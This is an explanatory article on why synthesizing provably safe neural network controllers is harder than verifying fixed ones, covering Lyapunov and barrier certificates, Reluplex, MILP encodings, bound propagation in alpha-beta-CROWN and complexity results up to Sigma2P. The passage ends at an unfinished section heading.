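# Why synthesizing safe learned controllers scales worse than verifying them

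## What is the difference between verifying a controller and synthesizing a safe one?

A controller is a rule that turns the current state of a system into an action. For example, a thermostat turns a room temperature into a heater setting, and a drone's autopilot turns position, tilt and speed into rotor thrusts. Engineers traditionally derive such rules from equations, but a trained neural network can serve as the rule instead. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists autonomous vehicles, robotic manipulation and power systems as fields where neural network controllers are increasingly common.

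Good behaviour in simulation is weak evidence that a controller is safe. A neural network can keep a drone upright in ten thousand test flights and still crash it from a starting state that none of those flights included. Engineers therefore want a mathematical proof that covers every state in a region. They can train the network first and then try to prove it safe, which is verification, or search for weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for which a proof exists, which is synthesis.

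Synthesis is usually harder than verification. In November 2026, *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* still described finding a neural controller together with its proof as challenging. The two tasks share much of their software, but they differ in how much is still unknown when the proving starts.

### The plant, the policy and a small example

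Control engineers call the system under control the plant. Its state x is a list of numbers, such as the angle and angular speed of a pendulum. The policy π (another word for the controller) maps the state to an action u = π(x), and the plant's dynamics f turn state and action into the next state. Plant and policy together form the closed loop:

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t)) = g(x_t)

With a fixed policy, g is an ordinary function with no choices left in it.

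Much of the work on proofs uses a ReLU network as the policy. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants, and then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative values with zero. This function is linear on either side of zero, so the whole network is piecewise linear. It divides the state space into regions and applies one linear formula in each.

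One dimension is enough to show the main ideas. Let the next state be x′ = 1.2x + u. Without any action the state grows by a fifth at every step, and a start at 0.5 passes 1 on the fourth step. The policy is a ReLU network with two neurons and one adjustable weight w:

u = −w·ReLU(x) + w·ReLU(−x)

Only the first term is nonzero when x is positive, and only the second when x is negative. In both cases u = −wx, so the closed loop is x′ = (1.2 − w)x.

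The safety property is that a state starting in the interval [−1, 1] never leaves it. With w = 0.5 the next state is 0.7x, which is closer to zero than x, so the property holds. The state stays inside exactly when |1.2 − w| ≤ 1, so the safe weights are 0.2 to 2.2. Below 0.2 the correction is too weak to cancel the growth. Above 2.2 it is so strong that the state lands farther from zero on the other side.

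### Certificates

That property is hard to establish because "never" covers every future step. Computing the states that the system can reach in ten steps shows only whether the property holds for those ten steps. A certificate avoids this limit. It is a function of the state that meets a condition on each single step, chosen so that applying the condition repeatedly guarantees the property at every future step.

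A Lyapunov function V certifies stability, meaning that the system settles at a target state x*. In the discrete-time version that Li and colleagues give, V is zero at x*, positive everywhere else, and satisfies

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x)

for some constant κ, which can be taken to lie between 0 and 1. The usual picture is energy: every step drains at least a fixed fraction of what is left. After t steps V is at most (1 − κ)^t times its starting value. That bound shrinks to zero, and for a continuous V on a bounded region the state has to approach x*.

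There is a catch. The inequality must hold at every state that the system visits, while an engineer can check it only on a bounded region, usually a box B. The remedy is to pick a level ρ and make a claim only about S, the states in B where V is below ρ. The full condition is then:

for every x in B, if V(x) < ρ, then V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) and g(x) lies in B.

The successor of any state in S is still in the box and its V is still below ρ, so it is also in S, and the same holds for every later state. S therefore lies inside the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the closed loop converges to the target. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* that this helps in practice because the check never has to cover more than one step of a trajectory.

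A barrier function h certifies safety without requiring the system to settle anywhere. It is negative at every unsafe state, and if h(x) ≥ 0, then h(g(x)) ≥ 0. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes this kind of rule as requiring that a property that holds on a set of states hold again at every state one transition later. A system that starts where h is nonnegative can therefore never reach an unsafe state, because no step takes h below zero. For systems that move in continuous time, Li and colleagues instead require that h fall no faster than a fixed multiple of its current value, so it can approach zero but not cross it.

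In the example with w = 0.5, V(x) = |x| is a Lyapunov function with κ = 0.3, and h(x) = 1 − |x| is a barrier function. Both are easy to guess because a state that starts anywhere in the safe interval stays in it. In most plants, some states that are still safe lead to unsafe ones. For example, a car two metres from a wall at motorway speed has not hit anything yet, but no policy can prevent the crash, so a valid h must be negative there too. The boundary between these states and those from which the car stays safe depends on the brakes, the road and the policy.

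For a long time, people constructed such certificates by hand. Abate notes that control engineers usually built Lyapunov functions as energy functions, based on the physics of the system, and that computer scientists used a related idea, ranking functions, to prove that programs terminate. A neural certificate is a neural network trained to satisfy the same conditions as these hand-built functions.

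### Three tasks

The notation C(π, V, x) means that the one-step condition holds at state x, where V is whichever certificate is in use. The symbol ∀ means "for all" and ∃ means "there exists". "Proving a controller safe" can refer to three different problems.

| Task | What is fixed at the start | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | policy and certificate | ∀x ∈ B: C(π, V, x) |
| Certificate search | policy only | ∃V ∀x ∈ B: C(π, V, x) |
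| Joint synthesis | neither | ∃π ∃V ∀x ∈ B: C(π, V, x) |

The small example shows why checking and certificate search are different problems even though the policy is fixed in both. Set w = 2, so that the next state is −0.8x. The policy is safe, and the state converges to zero, alternating in sign. Now let the certificate have a separate slope on each side: V(x) = a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(−x). With a = 1 and b = 2, the check fails even though the policy is safe, because V rises from 1 at x = 1 to 1.6 at the next state, −0.8. Any ratio a/b strictly between 0.8 and 1.25 would pass. Certificate search means finding such a ratio, and joint synthesis means finding w as well.

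A failed check shows that the certificate does not prove the policy safe, but the policy may still be safe. Only an actual trajectory into an unsafe state shows that the policy is unsafe.

Researchers use "verification" for both checking a certificate and searching for one. Li and colleagues, in their account of applications, use it for checking when the controller and certificate are both given. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), on systems with random noise, also uses it for finding a certificate for a pre-trained pendulum controller, and treats the joint search for controller and certificate as a separate problem. The wider usage is defensible, since in both cases the controller is already fixed and the question is whether it is safe. But a claim that verification handles larger systems than synthesis means little until one knows whether the certificate was given or had to be found.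 In the strict sense, verification means proving or refuting that a fixed network satisfies a stated property on every input in a region, and any neural certificate is also fixed. Certificate search verifies a controller too, but it has to synthesize the certificate to do so.

Another variant has no explicit policy and searches only for a control Lyapunov function, a function V such that every state has at least one action that decreases V. The pattern is ∃V ∀x ∃u. The controller then picks its action while the system runs, for example by solving a small optimization problem at each state. Abate contrasts this with work by Edwards and colleagues that learns an explicit policy alongside the certificate, as in joint synthesis.

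### The complexity classes behind the quantifiers

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work needed to solve them grows with input size, and several of its classes correspond to patterns of quantifiers.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³. NP is the class in which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, whether or not it can find one. The standard example is Sudoku, where filling in the grid is slow but checking a full grid takes seconds. Basu and Sabin (2026) also use this example in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of searching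 for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, but Fortnow believes they do, and so do most computer scientists, according to Basu and Sabin.

The class coNP, the counterpart of NP, contains claims of the form "for all x" that one short counterexample can refute. The claim that a fixed network is safe has this form, since a single unsafe state refutes it.

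Σ2P, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, contains claims of the form "there is a θ such that for all x". Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives a typical example, a formula that begins with "there exist strings z" and continues with "for all strings y". Confirming a guess for θ can itself be a coNP problem, whereas a correct guess for a problem in NP is easy to confirm. Researchers believe that Σ2P is strictly larger than both NP and coNP, but this too is unproven.

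The existential theory of the reals, ∃R, is the class of problems that reduce to deciding whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It contains NP and is probably larger, because a solution may involve numbers like √2, whose digits nobody can write out in full for checking.

These classes rank problems against one another but do not come with proved running times, so claims about running time need care. For decades many researchers assumed that 3-SAT, the textbook NP-complete problem (one of the hardest in NP), needs time exponential in the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI disproved this with a subexponential-time algorithm, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts. The algorithm is still far from polynomial, and P versus NP remains open.

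Set against the three tasks, the classes bring out something that the ordinary words hide. Two "there exists" quantifiers in a row merge into one, since looking for a policy and then a certificate is the same as looking for the pair. Certificate search and joint synthesis therefore share the pattern ∃∀, and only checking has the plain ∀. The pattern changes as soon as anything at all is missing. (States and weights are real numbers, whereas NP, coNP and Σ2P concern finite strings of bits, so the exact classification takes theorems.)

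### Safe, but also useful

As written, the formula for joint synthesis allows useless solutions. In the small example, h(x) = −|x| is negative at every unsafe state, as a barrier function must be. It is nonnegative only at x = 0, and from there the next state is 0 whatever the weight w. So h is a valid barrier function for any w, including 0.5, 0 and 50, but it proves only that a system starting at 0 stays there.

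Shi and colleagues describe the same problem for Lyapunov functions. Their condition applies only where V is below the level ρ, so training can satisfy it by making V large almost everywhere, which leaves a uselessly small region of attraction. To counter this, they add a term to the training loss that rewards a large region. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) prevents the problem for barrier functions by requiring h to exceed a positive threshold at every state outside the unsafe set. This rules out −|x|, but it also requires that the policy be able to keep the system safe from every one of those states, so the unsafe set has to include states like that of the car near the wall.

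A large certified region still does not make a controller good at its job. With w = 0.2 the next state equals the current one. Every start in [−1, 1] is safe for ever, and if the purpose was to bring the state to zero, the controller achieves nothing. A self-driving car that never leaves the garage has the same defect. The realistic task therefore has a second clause:

∃π ∃V: [∀x ∈ B: C(π, V, x)] and π performs well enough.

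In practice, the second clause often means staying close to a policy that already works. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) starts from a pre-trained policy and adds an imitation loss, a penalty that grows as the new controller's actions move away from the pre-trained policy's.

The demand shrinks the set of acceptable weights. If the state in the example must get at least a fifth closer to zero at every step, then |1.2 − w| ≤ 0.8, and the range from 0.2 to 2.2 narrows to 0.4 to 2.0. Suppose the motor is also weak, and the action may never exceed 0.6 in size. The largest action on the interval is w, so only weights from 0.4 to 0.6 remain. With a limit of 0.3, no weight is left, and the right answer to the synthesis problem is that no such controller exists in this family. A search that only tries one weight after another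 will never establish that.

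## How do solvers verify a fixed network?

Verifying the example controller with w = 0.5 means proving that the next state lies in [−1, 1] for every x in [−1, 1]. By hand this takes one line, because the next state is 0.7x. A network with hundreds of neurons has no such short formula, so a solver works from the individual neurons. With p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(−x), the next state is

x′ = 1.2x − 0.5p + 0.5q

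The crudest method is interval arithmetic, which computes a range for each quantity from the ranges of its inputs. Here 1.2x lies in [−1.2, 1.2], and p and q both lie in [0, 1], so x′ lies in [−1.7, 1.7]. This range is correct but too wide to prove that x′ stays within [−1, 1]. Reaching 1.7 would require x = 1, p = 0 and q = 1 at once, but x = 1 makes p equal to 1 and q equal to 0. Interval arithmetic ignores this relationship between x, p and q, while better methods preserve more of it.

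Interval arithmetic is sound, meaning that it never accepts a false property, but it is not complete. A complete verifier settles every case if it has enough time.

### Splitting each ReLU into two cases

A ReLU is called active when its input is at least zero and inactive otherwise. Once every ReLU has a definite case, the network is linear, and linear programming can decide in polynomial time whether a set of linear equations and inequalities has a solution. A verifier can therefore look for a counterexample, a state in [−1, 1] with x′ > 1, in one case at a time:

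| ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | States in this case | Next state | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | 0 to 1 | 0.7x | 0.7 |
| inactive | active | −1 to 0 | 0.7x | 0 |
| active | active | only 0 | 0 | 0 |
| inactive | inactive | only 0 | 0 | 0 |

No case contains a counterexample. The same search for x′ < −1 also comes up empty, so the controller is safe.

This is the basic pattern of a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides logical formulas over numbers by combining case splits with arithmetic. The trouble is that n ReLUs produce 2^n cases, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 ReLUs.

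*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of these cases by delaying the splits. Its algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming that keeps a trial value for every variable and repairs violated constraints one by one. Reluplex gives each ReLU separate input and output variables, and allows their values to violate the ReLU relation temporarily.

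They demonstrate it on a network with two ReLUs whose output equals its input on [0, 1]. The task is to determine whether an input in that range can produce an output of at least 0.5. All variables start at zero. The algorithm raises the output to 0.5, and the linear equations then require the first ReLU to output 0.5 as well. That ReLU's input is still zero, so the algorithm raises it to 0.5, which makes the network's input 0.5 too. These values satisfy every constraint, so the algorithm has found such an input without any splits.

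Reluplex splits a ReLU only after repairing it several times (five, in the implementation). A split also tightens the bounds on other variables, which often settles more ReLUs without splitting them. In the running example, choosing x ≥ 0 for the first ReLU implies −x ≤ 0, so the second one is inactive and two cases suffice instead of four. In experiments by Katz and colleagues, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the others. When the bounds contradict each other, the algorithm traces the contradiction to the split that caused it and can undo several later splits at once.

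The test case was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It consists of 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs, which advise the aircraft to turn or to carry on. Katz and colleagues first ran several solvers on eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a four-hour limit. Reluplex answered all eight, while general-purpose SMT solvers answered at most two. The linear-programming solver Gurobi quickly answered the three it could solve without case splits and ran out of time on the other five.

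They then tested real safety properties, including one that a network never reports "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved this property for 42 networks in about 11 minutes and 1,240 splits each, with splits nested 22 deep on average. Another property failed on 35 networks, and the solver produced a violating input for each, though the developers later judged this behaviour acceptable. A third query ran out of time.

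Reluplex calculates with rounded floating-point numbers because exact fractions would be at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues monitor the rounding error, but they state that this does not guarantee soundness. The program's answers are therefore very probably correct but not guaranteed, even though the algorithm is sound in theory. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

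### Giving each ReLU a yes-or-no variable

Mixed-integer linear programming, or MILP, optimizes a linear quantity under linear constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers. A whole-number variable that can only be 0 or 1 can record whether a ReLU is active. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, write y = ReLU(z), for an input z between a negative bound L and a positive bound U, as

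y ≥ z
y ≥ 0
y ≤ U·a
y ≤ z − L·(1 − a)
a ∈ {0, 1}

When a = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z gives y = z. When a = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0. In each case, the other upper limit on y is too loose to matter. Engineers call this a big-M formulation, after the large constant M traditionally used to switch a constraint off. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) describes it as the most widely used encoding of ReLUs.

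In the running example both ReLUs have L = −1 and U = 1, and the whole verification problem fits in a few lines:

maximize 1.2x − 0.5p + 0.5q, where −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and
p ≥ x, p ≥ 0, p ≤ a, p ≤ x + 1 − a
q ≥ −x, q ≥ 0, q ≤ b, q ≤ −x + 1 − b
a, b ∈ {0, 1}

The maximum is 0.7, at x = 1 with a = 1 and b = 0. Minimizing gives −0.7, so the controller is safe.

To find this maximum without trying every combination of a and b, a solver first drops the whole-number requirement and lets a and b take any value from 0 to 1. The result is an ordinary linear program. Because it allows every solution the original problem allows, its maximum is at least as high as the original maximum. If it is at most 1, the proof is complete. If not, the solver creates two copies of the problem, one with a = 0 and one with a = 1, and bounds each separately. This method, called branch and bound, splits a problem into smaller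 cases until the bounds settle each of them.

In the example, the first linear program already gives 0.7, so the solver doesn't need to branch. This depends on the constants. With L = −10 and U = 10, the constraints still describe the ReLUs correctly, but the first linear program gives 2.95 and the solver has to branch.

Tjeng and colleagues therefore tighten the bounds before starting the main search. They run interval arithmetic first, then use slower, tighter linear programs only for neurons whose input sign is still undetermined. A neuron whose input is never negative is stably active, and one whose input is never positive is stably inactive. Neither needs a yes-or-no variable. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) states in a definition that the number of these variables equals the number of unstable neurons, so the size of the search depends on that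 number and not on the size of the network.

### Replacing each ReLU by lines

Solving a linear program for every branch is slow. Bound propagation avoids it by computing guaranteed bounds directly from the weights, layer by layer. Li and colleagues describe how their verifier, α,β-CROWN, does this. For a ReLU whose input z lies between a negative L and a positive U, it uses one line below the function and one above:

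α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ U·(z − L)/(U − L), for any α from 0 to 1

The upper line connects the function's values at the two ends of the range. The lower line passes through the origin, and the solver is free to choose its slope α. A stable ReLU is already linear, so it needs no approximation.

The verifier starts at the output and works backward, replacing each ReLU by one of its lines until only the input x is left. For an upper bound, a ReLU with a positive coefficient gets its upper line and a ReLU with a negative coefficient gets its lower line. In the example, p has the coefficient −0.5 and q has +0.5, so p ≥ αx and q ≤ (1 − x)/2 give

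x′ ≤ 1.2x − 0.5αx + 0.25(1 − x) = (0.95 − 0.5α)x + 0.25

The right-hand side is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1.2 − 0.5α. With α = 1, the upper bound is 0.7 and the lower bound is −0.7 by the same calculation with the signs reversed, which proves safety. With α = 0, the upper bound is 1.2 and the proof fails, even though the controller is just as safe.

| Method | Bounds on x′ | Result |
|---|---|---|
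| Interval arithmetic | −1.7 to 1.7 | undecided |
| Lines, lower slope 0 | −1.2 to 1.2 | undecided |
| Lines, lower slope 1 | −0.7 to 0.7 | safe |
| Case splits or MILP | −0.7 to 0.7 (exact) | safe |

Every slope α from 0 to 1 gives a true bound, so a bad choice can only make the bound looser. Any α of at least 0.4 would have been enough here. Since the bound changes smoothly with α, the verifier can improve the slopes by gradient descent, the same method that trains networks.

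The linear program in the MILP method keeps both lower bounds, p ≥ 0 and p ≥ x, while bound propagation uses only one, which makes it less precise but faster. According to Li and colleagues, one backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. The same procedure can also compute L and U for neurons deep inside a network when it is applied to the part of the network that feeds them.

The method also works for functions other than ReLU, as long as lines can bound them from above and below. Li and colleagues list sine, tanh and multiplication among the operations their verifier supports. This matters for control because a pendulum's motion involves a sine, and the encoding of Tjeng and colleagues covers only piecewise-linear functions. The verifier can combine policy, plant and certificate into one calculation F(x) and prove that F is positive on a box. A condition such as "if V(x)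 < ρ, then V decreases" becomes "V(x) ≥ ρ, or V decreases", and a box passes if the bounds prove at least one of these alternatives everywhere in the box.

### Splitting what stays open

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier cuts the box into smaller boxes and bounds each one again, so using more boxes can make up for cruder bounds. If the verifier had used slope 0 in the example, it could still have finished the proof with two boxes by cutting [−1, 1] at zero. Both ReLUs are stable on each half, so the next state is exactly 0.7x. Even interval arithmetic succeeds with four boxes of width 0.5. On [0.5, 1], for instance, p is at least 0.5 and q is 0, so x′ is at most 1.2 − 0.25 = 0.95.

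In a typical run, α,β-CROWN first tries to refute the property by following the gradient from many candidate states toward a violation. If it finds one, the property is false and the run ends. Otherwise it computes bounds over the whole box once. If those are inconclusive, it starts splitting the box and keeps looking for violations in the smaller boxes. A run that reaches its time limit ends with "unknown", which is not evidence that the controller is unsafe.

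Where to cut the box makes a large difference. The simplest rule is to halve its longest side. Li and colleagues usually prefer to halve the side along which the linear bound changes most, which they find by multiplying each side's length by the size of that coordinate's coefficient in the bound.

For a network with thousands of inputs, such as an image classifier, cutting the input box is impractical, so verifiers split individual ReLUs instead, as Reluplex does. Plain bound propagation can then give bounds that are too loose, because it still uses the original box. In the example, the branch where the first ReLU is inactive has x ≤ 0 and p = 0. The upper line for q gives x′ ≤ 0.95x + 0.25, which still reaches 1.2 on the original box, at x = 1, even though x = 1 is outside this branch.

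Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solve this with an extra adjustable number β for each split, which is the β in the verifier's name. In the example, −βx is never negative on the branch when β ≥ 0, so adding it leaves the upper bound valid:

x′ ≤ (0.95 − β)x + 0.25

Setting β = 0.95 lowers the bound from 1.2 to 0.25 without a linear program. Wang and colleagues report that their method runs up to a thousand times as fast as branch and bound with linear programs on standard benchmarks.

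Lyapunov functions are hard to verify near the target state. V is zero there and stays zero, so the required decrease holds only as 0 ≤ 0, and bounds computed over a box around that state will almost always slightly violate it, however small the box. Li and colleagues therefore allow a small tolerance. Their example code accepts V(g(x)) ≤ 0.9·V(x) + 0.000001. Applied repeatedly, that inequality brings V down to about 0.00001 but not to zero. This is close enough for most engineering purposes, though it falls slightly short of proving convergence to the target state.

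### The worst case

All of these methods can take exponential time, which is probably unavoidable. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) proves that deciding whether some input in the box produces a bad output is NP-complete for ReLU networks with linear conditions on inputs and outputs. A network is safe if no such input exists, so proving safety is coNP-complete.

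Proving that the question is in NP requires a short hint that makes a "yes" answer easy to confirm. Katz and colleagues had proposed the bad input itself but had not shown that such an input can always be written with reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are active, from which linear programming can find the input.

To show that the question is as hard as anything in NP, they translate 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT problem asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and computes

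y = Σ |xᵢ − ½| − Σ (penalty of each clause)

Two ReLUs compute each absolute value, and one computes each penalty. For the clause above, the penalty is ReLU(C − A − B), which is 1 when A and B are false and C is true, and 0 for the other seven combinations. With n inputs between 0 and 1, the first sum reaches n/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. So y can reach n/2 only if some assignment satisfies every clause. Proving that y stays below n/2 amounts to proving that the 3-SAT problem has no solution.

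This network has a single hidden layer and a single output, so verification remains hard even for shallow networks. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that it also stays coNP-hard for every input set that contains an open region, however simple the set's shape.

Narrow networks are no easier to verify if they are deep. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that reachability is NP-complete for feedforward networks with at most four neurons in each layer. That result covers a single application of the network, and repeated application is harder still. They prove a similar result at width six for tanh and other smooth activation functions, when the reachability question allows a small tolerance.

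### Few inputs and few layers

The 3-SAT network needs one input per Boolean variable, so a problem with hundreds of variables needs hundreds of inputs. Controllers usually have far fewer inputs, such as the two numbers that describe a pendulum's state.

With few inputs, most of the 2^n combinations of active and inactive ReLUs never occur. In a network with one hidden layer and two inputs, each ReLU switches along a straight line in the plane. A hundred lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, so at most 5,051 of the roughly 10^30 combinations of a hundred ReLUs can occur inside them. In general, n neurons and d inputs give on the order of n^d regions. Ferlez and Shoukry's algorithm in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* lists the regions and solves a linear program for each output condition in each region. Its running time is polynomial in the number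 of neurons when the number of inputs is fixed, but exponential in the number of inputs. They prove this for networks with one hidden layer and for a special design called a two-level lattice.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, extend the idea to any fixed number of layers. Each additional hidden layer can cut every existing region into up to about n^d pieces, so a network with h hidden layers can have on the order of n^(hd) regions. With two inputs (d = 2) and a hundred neurons per layer (n = 100), the limit rises from 5,051 regions for one hidden layer to about 25 million for two and 130 billion for three. Because depth is in the exponent, the running time is polynomial only if both depth and the number of inputs are fixed.

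No algorithm can get rid of that exponent for networks of unlimited depth unless P equals NP. Even a network with one input can be hard to verify, because the digits of a single real number can encode a long list of true-or-false values, which successive layers can read one at a time. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) writes such a list in base 4, using only the digits 1 and 3. The gap between the two digits lets a ReLU network, whose output cannot jump from one value to another, tell them apart. The paper also constructs a small network that detects inputs far from any valid list. Reachability is therefore NP-complete for a single input between 0 and 1 and four neurons per layer, though it is polynomial with one neuron per layer. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) likewise proves that verification with one input and one output is NP-hard, by extracting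 binary digits.

Froese and colleagues also argued that listing the regions is essentially the best possible method. Their argument assumed that 3-SAT needs exponential time. OpenAI's algorithm refuted that assumption in October 2026, so the argument no longer rules out faster methods. The NP-hardness results do not depend on the assumption.

### Why most checks are easier than the worst case

Verification time depends less on the total number of ReLUs than on how many are unstable on the box. Sälzer and Lange show that reachability takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. Stable ReLUs don't count toward that limit because they are linear on the box.

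An experiment by Tjeng and colleagues shows how much computation this can save. They checked whether changing each pixel by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could alter a classifier's answer on images of handwritten digits. The solver took 3.5 seconds per image on average and did not need to branch on at least half of the images. When they computed the bounds on the neurons over all possible images, instead of the small box of allowed changes around each one, the average rose to 58 seconds and about 650 branches. The classifier was trained for robustness, so an ordinary network of the same size might have been harder to verify.

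A safety check for a controller has to cover the whole operating region, and many ReLUs are unstable over a region that large. Solvers split the region into small boxes, and most ReLUs are stable within each one. The number of boxes needed depends mainly on the number of state variables. A grid with 100 boxes per side has 10,000 boxes in two dimensions and a trillion in six.

Graphics processors can easily handle the smaller of these numbers. Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, and α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of boxes at once, so the two-dimensional grid fits into one batch. A trillion boxes would need millions of batches. In practice the verifier leaves a large box whole where the bounds already settle the property and splits only where the property is close to failing, instead of using a uniform grid.

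## Why does searching for safe weights add a level of difficulty?

A verifier takes fixed weights and checks whether a safety condition holds for every state x. Synthesis has to find weights θ for which it does. In the example controller, the state x = 0.1 alone allows any weight w from −8.8 to 11.2, because the condition there is 0.1·|1.2 − w| ≤ 1. The state x = 1 allows only 0.2 to 2.2. The designer has to choose one w before knowing the state, so it must satisfy the condition at every state. The problem would be easy if each state could have its own weight.

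This order of quantifiers also makes answers harder to confirm. A proposed θ doesn't show that safe weights exist until someone verifies it. Proving that no θ works requires showing that every θ has a bad state, which may differ from one θ to another.

If the weights take k bits to write down and the state takes n bits, brute-force verification tries 2^n states, and brute-force synthesis tries 2^(k+n) pairs of weights and states. When k is 10, synthesis requires at most 1,024 verifications, which may be quite manageable. But a network with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each has k = 32,000. The class Σ2P describes the difficulty that remains even when verification takes only one step. It contains the problems that NP could solve with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any coNP question in one step.

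Ordinary training has no "for all x" condition because it looks for weights that fit a finite list of examples, and running the network on each example confirms a fit. Even this is hard in the worst case. According to *Why ReLU?* (2026), it is NP-hard when the weights have finitely many bits and ∃R-complete when they are exact real numbers. Robust training minimizes over θ the largest loss that any allowed x can cause, which puts one optimization inside another. *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* (2024) proves that nested problems of this general kind are Σ2P-hard even when every function is a polynomial.

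### From a formula to a classifier

Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that the extra level exists for ReLU classifiers, networks that sort inputs into classes. A classifier is robust at an input if it assigns the same class to every input within a distance ε. Distance means the largest change in any coordinate. An attack searches for a nearby input that gets a different class. Inputs have a fixed number of bits, like the pixels in an image file.

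Attacking a ReLU classifier is NP-complete. Like Sälzer and Lange, Marro and Lombardi prove the hardness by translating a 3-SAT formula with n variables into a network. The attack starts at the centre (½, …, ½) with ε = ½, so it can move to any point of the cube [0, 1]^n. A coordinate above ½ means "true" and any other value means "false". The network outputs class 1 if the input differs from the centre and encodes a satisfying assignment, and class 0 otherwise. Since the centre is in class 0, an attack succeeds exactly when the formula has a solution.

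A ReLU network cannot really jump from 0 to 1 at ½, but fixed precision gets around this. If different values are always at least μ apart, then

(ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − μ))/μ

is 0 for z ≤ 0 and 1 for z ≥ μ, and no possible value of z lies on the slope between them.

For robust training, Marro and Lombardi start from a Σ2P-complete relative of 3-SAT with two quantifiers. Given a formula R(a, y) with two groups of variables, the problem is to decide whether some choice of a leaves no y that makes R true. They turn the variables a into adjustable parameters of the network and the variables y into its inputs. The network outputs class 1 when the input differs from the centre and R(a, y) is true. A choice of a is therefore robust at the centre exactly when no y makes R true.

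Two small formulas with one parameter and one input variable show both outcomes:

| Formula R(a, y) | a = 0 | a = 1 | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a or y) and (a or not y) | never true | always true | a = 0 |
| (a or y) and (not a or not y) | true for y = 1 | true for y = 0 | none |

In the second formula, each value of a has a successful attack that fails against the other value. With k such parameters, there are 2^k combinations of values to refute. Finding robust parameters is thus Σ2P-complete, even when the network only has to be robust at a single input.

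The theorem as printed contains a slip. It asks for a θ such that *if* θ is valid, *then* the network is robust. An invalid θ, such as a = 5 in the table, makes this implication true automatically, so the answer would be yes whenever an invalid θ exists. The appendix shows what Marro and Lombardi meant, because both halves of the proof there require θ to be valid *and* robust. With that reading the proof works. (The appendix has a slip of its own: the printed OR gate outputs 1 even when both inputs are 0. A strict threshold fixes it.)

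### What the restriction on parameters contributes

The validity condition matters because the problem is trivial without it. If every weight can change, setting the last layer's weights to zero makes the network assign every input to the same class, so it is perfectly robust but useless. Marro and Lombardi do not require accuracy, so only the validity condition in their theorem excludes this network.

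Their reduction fixes all the weights that encode the formula and allows the remaining parameters to be only 0 or 1. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows on a similar network why values in between are a problem. There, setting a variable u to ½ makes both "u" and "not u" count as 0, so even the clause "u or not u" comes out false. The searcher can therefore avoid choosing a truth value for a variable, and the network then outputs yes for a formula whose correct answer is no.

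If the parameters have fixed precision, the reduction can do without the 0/1 rule by passing each parameter through the same threshold gate as the inputs, so that anything above ½ counts as 1. It still needs the fixed weights, because freeing them would allow the constant network again.

The theorem applies to networks in which most of the weights are fixed at worst-case values and only some parameters are left to set. It does not apply to training a network from scratch, where every weight is free. In that case, robustness at one input is easy, and any difficulty must come from also requiring the network to be useful.

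The restriction to classifiers is less serious. In control, the plant often rules out trivial solutions. In the example, setting w = 0 makes the state grow by a fifth at every step. The hardness also carries over to a toy plant. Let the state lie in the cube [0, 1]^n, let the action u be the class that the network outputs (0 or 1), and let the plant add 2u to the first coordinate at every step. If the network outputs 0 everywhere, the state never moves, but any state in the cube where it outputs 1 leaves the cube at the next step. The cube is therefore safe forever exactly when the network outputs 0 on all of it, so finding safe parameters is as hard as finding robust ones. This plant is artificial, but it shows that the extra level does not depend on anything specific to classification.

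### How much a worst case says

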